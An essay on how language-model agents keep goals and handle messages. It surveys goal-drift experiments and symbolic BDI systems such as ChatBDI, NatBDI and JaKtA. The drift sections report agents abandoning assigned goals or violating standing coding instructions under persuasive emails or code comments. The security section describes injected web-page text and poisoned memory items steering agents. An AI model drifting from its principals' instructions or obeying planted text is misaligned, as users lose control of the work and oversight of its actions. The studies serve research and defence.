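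*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers an explanation of why text in a transcript would influence a model the way a stored belief would. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. The training data did not identify the writers. Even so, a simple classifier could identify which kind of writer had produced a document with 98% accuracy, using the network's internal state halfway through it. The network continued each document in line with the apparent writer's beliefs, although it had no consistent beliefs of its own.

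Andreas reviews evidence that larger language models also do this, though imperfectly. If the same holds for agents, an agent is more likely to keep to its goal if it has done so earlier in the transcript, and more likely to stray if it has already strayed.

### What coding agents add

Coding agents extend the plain loop with task lists, written plans, approvals, message queues and summaries. Some of these resemble intentions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026), a review comparing ten older architectures with current agents, gives a test for whether they are intentions. Under this test, a task field is a commitment only if the running program records why the task remains active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it.

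**Task lists.** Codex gives the model a tool called `update_plan`. It takes a plan and an optional explanation, but has no field for when the agent may drop the plan. The model can replace the whole list at any time. The list is therefore only a reminder, but it helps because each update puts the plan back near the end of a long transcript.

**Written plans.** A plan saved in a file survives even if the harness discards the transcript. Some coding agents write a plan and wait for the user to approve it before editing anything. The approval records an agreement, which is closer to a commitment than the plan alone. But unless the harness compares later edits with the approved plan, the agent can depart from it as easily as from any other text.

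**Approval before execution.** Codex's opening prompt contains instructions on when to ask the user before running a command, and a *sandbox* (a restricted environment) limits what commands can do. Unlike a task list, the sandbox is enforced by code, but it doesn't stop the agent from abandoning its task halfway. It also covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

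**Queued messages.** Many coding agents let the user type during a run. The harness holds the message and adds it to the transcript between model calls, much as the 1995 interpreter collected new events after each action. A queued message is a percept, and the model has to determine whether it adds to, changes or cancels the task. The message itself doesn't record a commitment or restate an existing one.

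An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and fill the context window. Codex users originally had to ask for a conversation to be replaced with a written summary. The harness now shortens the conversation automatically when it passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. A summary can remind the model of a commitment, but if it leaves out a condition such as "near the airport", the next call may have no trace of it. The harness cannot search the encrypted item for the missing words, so these omissions are harder to catch.

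None of the five additions passes Fan and Lan's test as it stands. They suggest what a fuller record should store, and for the hotel it might look like this:

```
goal:         two nights near the airport, rated 4 or more
reason:       user's request, as changed in item 8
plan:         redo both filters, then book the cheapest
keep while:   at least one hotel qualifies
reconsider:   on a new user message or a price rise
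authority:    user may change the goal; model may change the plan
status:       active
```

If the harness only pasted this record into the prompt, it would be one more reminder. To make it a commitment, the harness has to act on it, for instance by keeping the run going while the status is active and the database contains no reservation. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) describes the equivalent of commitment as a guarded pipeline. Once the agent has adopted an intention, it proceeds through validated steps until a trigger, such as new evidence or a failed precondition, makes it reconsider. Fan and Lan present the idea that such records improve performance only as a hypothesis, and list stale commitments and endless switching among the ways it could fail.

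### Drift over long runs

Even with reminders, agents can depart from their instructions as a run goes on, a tendency called *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm, where an agent bought and sold stocks over a series of trading quarters. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as maximizing profit, while emails and news articles argued for a competing one, such as cutting emissions, without directly telling it to switch.

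The drift score measures how much less of its available budget the agent put into stocks matching its goal than it did in a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A firmer prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

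In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to an end, then detect that the firm had reached a target and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks left over from the first phase than at buying the right new ones. A BDI programmer could put that sale in a plan triggered by reaching the target, whereas the plain loop relies on the model to initiate it.

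Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one long message repeating a single token, most drift scores fell well below those in the original test, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, as Andreas's account would predict. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

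Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a firmer prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, every model showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had GPT-4o mini run the firm for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave its transcript to a newer model, which ran the firm for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal in the instructions.

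In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched reliably when it could reason before answering. An agent may therefore keep pursuing its old goal if the harness silently edits the goal at the top of the transcript, which is another reason to announce changes at the end, as Codex does.

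Some of what looks like drift comes from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to the profit goal only when its instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. This fix required no change to the loop.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used a less artificial setting than investment firms with only two possible goals. It tested models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that loads a file of standing instructions into the prompt. The agent completed 12 programming tasks in a row, and each experiment had ten runs. In one experiment, the file included an instruction to use a stored login check for speed, while comments in the code gave security reasons for repeating the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was violating it in every run. Claude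 Haiku 4.5 never violated it in this experiment, and Grok Code Fast 1 did in only one run, though both broke other instructions under pressure.

The agents gave way more readily when the comments appealed to security or privacy than to speed or convenience. Repeating a security check in response to these comments was not necessarily good judgement, because the comments came from whoever had last edited the code, and that person may have had no authority over the task. A comment in a file is a percept, but here it worked as a change of goal because the loop has no separate place for goals and no rule about who may change them. The researchers detected violations by searching the agent's code for particular strings. A harness could run the same search after every task and reject any edit with a violation.

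### Good plans, badly carried out

An explicit plan does not help much if the agent cannot carry it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested planning and execution separately, using 104 tasks on live websites. To test execution, the researchers gave the agent a plan based on experts' annotations and had a model check after each stage whether the agent had achieved that subgoal. With GPT-5 nano, the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Its task success rate was 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

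The errors were mostly mundane. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to an address led to pages that did not exist. One failure in ten came from repeating the same action more than three times, a pattern Yao and colleagues had seen in 2022. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34% were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a code-generated list of valid actions. Even with the list, a model that was unsure tended to pick arbitrarily.

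Letting the agent replan once after a failure raised its success rate substantially, even though the new plans were less like the human ones. After seeing the website, the agent could write steps it was able to perform. The models were small and cheap, and GPT-5 nano also judged the results, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. They do show that an agent can have a good plan and a check on every subgoal and still fail most of the time.

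### The case for leaving the loop plain

A designer who adds structure has to decide in advance what the agent will need to represent. The transcript can hold a request like "somewhere my mother would like" in the user's own words, even if the designer never wrote a predicate or plan for it. A better model can also make better use of the same transcript, while a hand-written rule does not improve with the model.

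One argument against this is that errors compound over many steps. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step, a 30-step task succeeds about 4% of the time. An agent from Utah, described later, uses a seven-phase structure to address this problem.

But plain loops do complete long tasks. The formula makes this look unlikely because it assumes that the agent never corrects an error and that errors do not cluster. Relaxing either assumption changes the result a great deal, even if each step still succeeds 90% of the time at the first attempt.

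| Assumption about errors | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent and never corrected | 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% |
| Independent, but the agent repairs nine in ten | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% |
| All fall in the same tenth of tasks, and never corrected | 90% |

The plain loop gives the model a chance to repair errors, because every tool result goes into the next call. A coding agent that breaks something can run the tests, read the failure and try again. Errors can also lead to more errors, as when the models in Menon and colleagues' experiment took over a drifting transcript and made it worse. When that happens, the result could be worse than the formula predicts. The outcome depends on how often the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

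The best evidence that agents can sustain long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's software tasks, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. If a 12-hour task took 300 steps, a 50% success rate under the simple formula would require 99.8% reliability at every step. Either the models have become that reliable or they correct most of their mistakes.

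METR's figures don't show how much structure an agent needs, because the evaluation compared models, not harness designs. Long horizons are also hard to measure. The estimate Cotra gives has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, which would be a poor standard for an agent spending someone's money.

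The case for a plain loop is strongest when the agent can detect its own mistakes. METR's new evaluations also included work that requires judgement, and the models did less well on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. The hotel assistant faces both kinds of task. It can look up whether a reservation exists, but it has no tool that can check whether the user's mother would like the hotel.

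## Turning messages into beliefs and goals: ChatBDI

In the plain loop, a comment in a file could change what an agent pursued, because the code did not separate information from instructions. Symbolic agents separate the two when a message arrives. In Jason, every message between agents carries a *performative*, a label for the sender's purpose. The sender uses `tell` to offer the content as a belief and `achieve` to ask the receiver to adopt it as a goal. People don't supply these labels in ordinary sentences. ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando present in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), lets people talk to Jason agents in plain language and uses a language model to infer the missing label.

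### What `tell` and `achieve` change

Performatives come from speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speech as a kind of action. A speaker who says "the door is open" usually wants to change what the hearer believes, while one who says "open the door" wants to change what the hearer does. A human hearer infers the speaker's aim from wording and context. In the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), the 1990s message format that Jason uses, the sender states that aim explicitly.

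An early definition of KQML's `tell` required the sender to believe the content and to know that the receiver wanted to hear it. Nobody can check that condition for an arbitrary program, because it is unclear what, say, an old booking database believes. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, instead define each performative by what it changes inside an AgentSpeak agent that receives it. Without some of the bookkeeping, their two rules are:

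```
tell b:      if SocAcc(sender, tell, b)
                 add b[sender] to the beliefs
                 add the event +b[sender]

achieve g:   if SocAcc(sender, achieve, g)
                 add the event +!g
```

`SocAcc`, short for social acceptance, is a function that the agent's designer writes. It takes a message's sender, performative and content. If it returns false, the agent discards the message.

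Suppose the hotel assistant is a Jason agent and the booking website sends it `tell full(astoria)`. The assistant adds the belief, marked with the website's name, and this event can trigger a plan to respond. If the user sends `achieve room_booked(centre, 2)`, the event triggers the booking plan without changing the assistant's beliefs. What the assistant does next still depends on its plan library. As Vieira and colleagues point out, an agent's plan for a delegated goal might be to reply that it won't pursue it.

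Current protocols leave more of the interpretation to the receiver. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), A2A and MCP, which connect language-model agents to each other and to tools, standardize a message's envelope but not its meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes bringing back eight performatives, including inform, request and query. However, a performative is just more prompt text unless code enforces rules like the two above.

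### Where a belief came from

The name in square brackets is the source label. Jason's developers introduced these labels when they added messages to the language, because an agent could then acquire beliefs in three ways. The label is another agent's name if the belief came from a message, `percept` if the agent observed it, or `self` if it is a note the agent wrote while running a plan.

A plan can require a belief to come from a particular source. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a rescue plan applies only if the agent has seen someone drowning, so a passer-by's report is not enough. Another plan requires two named witnesses to have reported the same thing. If a sender withdraws a claim with `untell`, the agent removes that sender from the belief's sources and drops the belief only if no other source remains.

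Jason also labels goals with their source, although the formal rule for `achieve` does not. A programmer can therefore give a booking plan the trigger `+!room_booked(Area, Nights)[source(user)]`, so that the same goal from a website will not start the plan.

The labels don't always identify the original source of information. If a plan copies something the website reported into a new note, the note is labelled `self` and the website's name is lost. The formal rules also leave out chains of sources, such as a claim that one agent heard from another. A label is also only as reliable as the system that delivers the messages. *CoordX Types* (2026) notes that neither the original KQML paper nor the message specification of its successor, FIPA-ACL, defines how to authenticate a message.

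### One sentence, there and back

ChatBDI adds an interpreter agent, ChatBDInt, between the people and the other agents. ChatBDInt first sends each agent new plans using `tellHow`, a performative whose content is a plan, so programmers do not have to edit the agent's code. The new plans let the agent list its plans, report a message it cannot process and share its vocabulary, which consists of its current beliefs and the triggers and conditions of its plans.

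The table adapts an example from Gatti and colleagues. A user called Giacomo writes to an agent called `maria` that there is a 255-euro bid for the Paris to Athens flight on 15 December. The last two rows apply if `maria` has a plan for replying to new bids.

| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get the vocabulary | ChatBDInt and `maria` | A list that includes `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)` |
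| Classify the sentence | Language model | `tell` |
| Find the closest item | Embedding model | The April bid |
| Rewrite that item to fit the sentence | Language model | `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)` |
| Deliver the message | ChatBDInt | A `tell` that appears to come from Giacomo |
| Run the agent's cycle | Jason | A new belief labelled `source(giacomo)`, and an event that triggers the reply plan |
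| Send a reply | `maria` | `tell highest_bid(255)` |
| Translate the reply | Language model | "Yours is the highest bid so far, at 255 euros." |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. ChatBDI computes one for the sentence and one for each item in the vocabulary, then compares them by the angle between them. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the cosine distance is:

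`distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)`

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. ChatBDI picks the item with the smallest distance if that distance is below a set threshold. Otherwise, the user gets a "not understood" message.

This step ties the language model to words the agent already uses. Without it, the model might translate Giacomo's sentence as `offer(paris, athens, 255)`, a reasonable translation that would match none of `maria`'s plans. The model still has to choose the performative and fill in the details. It also writes the replies, which is easier because an agent's message already includes its performative.

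Gatti and colleagues tried ChatBDI on programs that other people had written. In an auction, a human bid alongside the software agents and won with a second bid. The auctioneer's code treated the human like any other bidder. In a simulated household with a robot that fetches beer, users could ask how an agent would handle an event. The agent sent back the relevant plan, and the language model described it in English.

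A third program, in which an agent called `giacomo` hires companies to build a house, needed more work. *ChatBDI* (2025), a shorter paper by the same researchers, explains that they had to add two plans to `giacomo` so that it could receive and answer a request to build a house. ChatBDI can translate a request for an existing agent, but it can't give the agent the ability to carry it out.

### How often the translation was right

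For their main test, Gatti and colleagues wrote 229 sentences about ten subjects, such as cooking, banking and booking, and paired each sentence with the correct performative and content. They ran the sentences repeatedly through small open models on a 2021 laptop, varying the model and its settings.

| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right item in the vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
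| Choose the performative | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Get both performative and content right | 17.5% | Not given |

On average, about one message in six came out entirely right. That figure leaves out mistakes at the embedding step, because the content test gave the model vocabulary items with the correct predicate (the word before the brackets). But it counts as failures some trivial errors that a few lines of code could correct, such as a wrong capital letter or quotation mark. Other errors were harder to detect and repair.

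The best models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. ChatBDI can switch models without changes to the agents. A more lasting limitation is that the test covered only `tell` and two kinds of question, `askOne` and `askAll`. It left out `achieve`, so it did not measure how often models confuse a fact with a request to act, which is the mistake most likely to cost a user money.

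### How a misread message changes the agent

Many of the wrong performatives came from questions phrased as statements or commands. "Tell me if the Astoria is full" contains the word "tell", but it is a question. If ChatBDI sends it as `tell full(astoria)`, the hotel assistant adds the belief that the Astoria is full instead of answering. The booking plan's condition includes `not full(Hotel)`, so the user's question rules out the Astoria. A condition that counted only reports with the label `percept` would prevent this.

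The translation can also turn a request into a statement of fact. Suppose the user writes, "I need a room booked in the centre for two nights," and the translation is `tell room_booked(centre, 2)`. The content is correct, but because of `tell`, the assistant now believes that the room is booked and has no goal of booking it. If the user later asks whether the room is booked, the assistant can answer yes. The opposite mistake, translating "the room is booked" as `achieve`, could produce a second reservation.

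Other sentences have no counterpart in the agent's vocabulary. "Somewhere my mother would like" may be too far from every item, in which case the user sees "not understood" and can rephrase, but that won't help if the agent has no plan for judging hotels by a mother's taste. A looser threshold would let more sentences through, but some would match the wrong item. "Cancel my room" might match `room_booked`, since embeddings often place opposites close together when they concern the same subject.

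Under Vieira and colleagues' rules, an agent that receives a `tell` stores the belief but discards the event if no plan has a matching trigger. The agent then does nothing about the belief, even though the translation succeeded and the belief is correct. The user may not notice that a plan is missing.

Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that translations may be wrong and call for fail-safe mechanisms. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring formal arguments, has one that would suit ChatBDI. A model translates a plain-English request into a formal statement, and code checks the result. A second model call then compares the statement with the request and flags any mismatch, but doesn't block the statement. ChatBDI could also translate its output back into English before delivering it. Most users would notice the problem if they read "I'll record that your room is already booked."

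### A web page and a user in one transcript

In a plain transcript, the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model in the same input. The harness usually labels each message as coming from the user or a tool. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by these roles, in the order system, developer, user, tool. The role labels resemble Jason's source label, but the model has to apply the ranking itself each time. In Jason, a website's message cannot trigger a plan that requires `source(user)`, whatever the message contains.

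Role markers are also coarse. *PIPES* (2026) points out that a browser tool may combine an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one block of text, so the model has to infer who wrote each part. The model cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text has influenced it, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, legitimate evidence influences it too. For example, a page reporting that the Astoria is full should change what the assistant does.

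*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compared showing source labels to a model with enforcing them in code, using six models and untrusted items planted in the agent's memory. When the models could see the labels but no code enforced them, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on four models, 15% of the time on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% of the time on a Llama model. With enforcement, no attack succeeded on five of the six models. On the Llama model, 4.7% of attacks still succeeded, and each time the simulated user had approved the action when asked.

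Enforcement made almost no difference for the models that already respected labels. The paper still recommends it, because a developer cannot know in advance how a model will treat labels, and an update can change its behaviour.

### What a message should be able to change

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, divides an agent's work into three stages. The agent forms beliefs from its inputs, turns them into an intention, and then needs permission to act. The survey traces many different attacks to one weakness in the last stage. Permissions are usually fixed in advance, while the reliability of the agent's beliefs changes with everything it reads. For example, an assistant with permission to book rooms keeps that permission after reading an unreliable page, and an ordinary permission check does not consider which text led to the booking.

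Their remedy is to compare trust with risk before each action:

`safety margin = (trust in beliefs × trust in intention) / risk of the action`

Trust in beliefs is the product of three scores, which rate the source of the information, the model's confidence and the consistency of its conclusions, so a low source score keeps trust low even if the model is certain. The system prompt and authenticated users get the highest source scores, and unverified third parties get the lowest. Risk is the largest of three other scores, which rate how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread.

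The agent acts if the margin is high and asks the user if it is moderate. If the margin is low, the system blocks the action. The next table applies these rules to the hotel assistant, with invented scores and with cut-offs at 1 and 1.5.

| Origin of the idea | Trust | Search again (risk 0.1) | Make a non-refundable booking (risk 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.95 | 9.5: act | 1.06: ask the user |
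| Text on a hotel's page | 0.3 | 3: act | 0.33: block |

The page can prompt another search, which does little harm if the page is wrong, but it cannot cause a booking. The arithmetic is more precise than the evidence behind it, because Shi and colleagues choose the scores by hand in their own worked cases. They offer the framework mainly as a way to organise existing research. The general rule, that sources an agent can trust less should be able to change less, holds without exact numbers.

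Jason's `SocAcc` can already apply a simple version of this rule, because it checks the sender and the performative together. A designer can set it to accept `tell` messages from a website but refuse `achieve` messages, so the website can supply beliefs but never goals.

This protection works only if the performative comes from somewhere other than the untrusted text. ChatBDI infers it from the wording, which is reasonable for a user who is entitled to make requests. If a developer passed web pages through the same translator, a page's wording would determine whether its content became a belief or a goal. It is safer for the harness to assign `tell` to everything a tool returns. A related problem is that ChatBDI labels a message as coming from the human even when the model has mistranslated it. Jason lets programmers define extra labels, so ChatBDInt could mark each message as a translation,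 and a plan that spends money could require confirmation first.

A correctly labelled belief can still mislead an agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes mistaking data for a command from making a bad decision because the data is slanted or false. If a hotel's page exaggerates its rating, the assistant can correctly treat the rating as a claim by the hotel and still book the wrong room. The booking plan could guard against this by requiring the same rating from a second source, as in the example with two witnesses. That works only if the second source did not copy it from the first.

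## Letting a model choose or write the plans: NatBDI and JaKtA

Suppose the user writes "Cancel my room" and ChatBDI correctly turns this into `achieve room_cancelled(astoria)`. If the hotel assistant's library has no plan for cancelling, the goal fails, even if the assistant can perform every action a cancellation needs. An AgentSpeak(L) agent can get stuck like this if it has no *relevant* plan, meaning one whose trigger matches the event. It can also get stuck if it has relevant plans but none is *applicable*, because none of their conditions hold at that moment.

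Programmers therefore have to foresee the situations the agent will meet. Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren, in *Generalised BDI Planning*, trace this burden to the first BDI systems, whose designers relied on stored plans because the planning software of the time was too limited. Researchers later connected planners to BDI agents. *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2015) describes how an agent with no applicable plan can construct one for its goal, or one that makes the condition of an existing plan true. But a conventional planner needs a formal statement of what each action requires and what it changes. AgentSpeak(L) programs don't contain one, so to a planner `reserve(Hotel, Nights)` is only a name. A language model can infer from the name what the action probably does.

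Two systems use language models to fill this gap while the BDI interpreter still runs the control cycle. NatBDI uses a model to determine whether an existing plan applies, and an extension of the agent language JaKtA uses one to write the missing plan. In a later agent from Utah, by contrast, every stage calls a model.

### Plans and beliefs as English sentences

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, designed NatBDI for text-based worlds, where each observation is a paragraph of English. Code splits the paragraph into sentences and stores each one as a belief. Programmers write the plans in English too, using a few fixed keywords:

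```
IF your task is to fetch the pot
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
    AND you see a closed cupboard
THEN:
    open the cupboard,
    take out the pot
```

The three parts correspond to an AgentSpeak(L) plan's trigger, condition and body. A line in the body that starts with `PLAN TO` is a subgoal. For example, a plan for melting ice can begin with `PLAN TO fetch the pot`.

In Jason, the interpreter checks a condition by looking for a matching fact. NatBDI can't do this, because an observation may describe the room and the cupboard in separate sentences, with different words from the plan's. It instead uses *textual entailment*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the agent has two beliefs, one that the room is called the kitchen and another describing a cupboard with its door shut. The entailment model compares each belief with each of the plan's two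 conditions. It finds that the first belief entails "you are in the kitchen" and the second entails "you see a closed cupboard". A belief supports each condition, so the plan applies.

With *B* for the set of beliefs and *C* for the plan's conditions, the rule is:

`B entails C  if, for every c in C, some b in B entails c`

The model labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and NatBDI counts both contradiction and neutral as "no". Jason's `not full(astoria)` succeeds if the agent has no belief that the Astoria is full, but a NatBDI plan with the condition "the Astoria is not full" needs a belief that supports that condition. A NatBDI assistant that had never checked for vacancies would therefore not book.

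The rule also requires each condition to follow from a single belief. An agent that believes "the Astoria is the cheapest hotel" and "the Astoria is in the centre" would reject a plan with the condition "the cheapest hotel is in the centre", because neither belief implies it alone, even though the two together do.

After every action, NatBDI discards its old beliefs and stores the sentences of the new observation. This works in Ichida and colleagues' test environment because each observation describes the agent's surroundings in full. With this method, the hotel assistant would lose its search results as soon as it opened another page.

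When no plan applies, or a plan fails, NatBDI switches to a *fallback policy*, a neural network trained on the task by trial and error. The policy returns one action at a time, and the agent gives up if it needs the policy for more than 50 turns.

### What the plans added in ScienceWorld

Ichida and colleagues tested the design in ScienceWorld, a text game based on elementary-school science. The easier of their two tasks was to find a non-living thing and put it in a container. The harder one was to melt a substance, which usually meant finding the substance, a suitable pot and a working source of heat. They varied the number of plans in the library and recorded how much of the score the agent earned through the fallback policy.

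| Task | Plans in the library | Average score (maximum 1) | Part earned by the fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Find | 8 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Melt | 4 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Thirteen plans raised the melting score from almost zero to two-thirds. The policy did better at the easier task partly because the game awards half the points for picking up a non-living object.

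The researchers based these plans on solutions that ScienceWorld's creators had supplied, and they generated the plans for moving between rooms by automatic search. An agent with near-optimal solutions in its library should outperform a policy that rarely manages to melt anything. The plans did not cover versions of the melting task in which the stove is broken, and the fallback policy was too weak to find another way to heat the pot.

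The comparison of entailment models is more informative about the design, because it kept the plans the same and changed only the model that judged whether they applied. The accuracy column shows each model's result on a standard entailment test.

| Entailment model | Parameters | Accuracy | Find score | Melt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
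| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The most accurate model was less than nine percentage points better than the least accurate, but its melting score was almost three times as high. Plans contain subgoals, which need plans of their own, and one wrong judgement can abort the whole structure and prevent the agent from reaching any later subgoal. The melting scores average only nine versions of the task, so the exact ratio means little. All three models are tiny by current standards, and a large language model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though each check would take more computation.

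### Asking a model for a missing plan

NatBDI can apply an existing plan to new wording, but it can't write one for a goal that nobody anticipated. An extension of the JaKtA language can generate plans for such goals. *Blending BDI Agents with Object-Oriented and Functional Programming with JaKtA* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the language, which resembles Jason but runs inside Kotlin, a general-purpose programming language. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) added a procedure that gets plans from a language model while the agent is running. A master's thesis with the same title (Battistini, 2025) describes the code and reports a larger experiment.

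The test agent is a robot on a small grid. It has the goal `reach(home)` but no plans, and it can perceive only its own cell and the cells next to it.

A programmer can decide when to generate a plan by including the action `generate_plan` in another plan. In the experiments, the interpreter did it automatically whenever a goal failed for lack of a plan. In Jason's notation, the rule is:

`-G : missing_plan_for(G) <- generate_plan(G); G.`

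Here `-G` is the event that goal G has failed. The agent generates a plan for G and pursues G again. In Battistini's code, the agent generates a plan only when it has no relevant one. If it has relevant plans but their conditions are false, the interpreter logs which conditions failed and doesn't call the model. The hotel assistant could therefore get a new plan for cancelling a room, but not an alternative to a booking plan whose condition fails.

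The interpreter next builds a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. One part is the same every time. It tells the model to act as a BDI agent, explains the parts of a plan and sets out the format of the answer. The other part describes this agent:

- the kinds of belief it can have, such as `obstacle(Direction)`
- the beliefs it has now, such as `free(north)`
- the goals it knows, such as `reach(Object)`
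- the actions it can perform, such as `move(Direction)`
- the goal that needs a plan

Programmers can attach a description to each belief, goal and action, because names can be cryptic. The description of `reach(Object)`, for example, specifies that the object must end up in the robot's own cell. Programmers can also add remarks with advice about the environment or how to use an action. The model may invent goals and beliefs if it needs them, but the prompt forbids inventing actions, because there would be no code to carry them out.

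The answer must be in YAML, a plain-text format common in configuration files. Ciatto and colleagues chose it over AgentSpeak(L) because models have probably seen much more of it in training. One plan that an expert wrote for comparison would look like this in the required format:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(Object)
CONDITIONS:
  - not there_is(Object, AnyDirection)
OPERATIONS:
  - execute getDirectionToMove(Direction)
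  - execute move(Direction)
  - achieve reach(Object)
```

If the robot can't see the object, it picks a random free direction, moves one cell and tries again. Of the two remaining plans, one moves the robot onto an object in a neighbouring cell, and the other does nothing when the robot has already arrived. If the model also invents a goal or belief, it must list and explain it in a separate block.

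A parser finds the YAML blocks, converts them into plans and collects any errors. The interpreter adds the plans to the library, replacing any existing plan with the same trigger and condition. The intention then continues as if the plans had been there from the start. If a new plan contains a goal that has no plan, the interpreter can call the model again when it reaches that goal.

The interpreter tracks each step in a generated plan and removes the plan from the library if a step fails. It never removes handwritten plans this way. If every step succeeds, it treats the plan as executable, but as Battistini points out, this does not show that the plan achieves its goal. If the call to the model fails or the answer contains no usable plan, the goal fails, as it would have without a model.

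Calls in Battistini's experiment took about 1.5 seconds on average and up to six seconds. That is a long time for an agent that must respond to events, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan and letting the others continue.

### How well the generated plans worked

Ciatto and colleagues ran the robot five times with each of four models. It reached home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few runs, the ranking is uncertain.

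They also assessed the plans themselves, counting how many used variables and could therefore be reused for other objects, how many were redundant, and how often the model misused a belief or goal described in the prompt. Another language model scored the plans' resemblance to the expert's from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's plans scored highest, at 0.60. Gemini's plans all used variables, as the expert's did, but succeeded only once.

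Battistini ran a bigger test, with 360 runs and a partly different set of models, and varied the prompt and the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached home. It excludes eight unsuccessful runs in which the interpreter requested plans more than once.

| Model | No descriptions | Descriptions | Descriptions and remarks |
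|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

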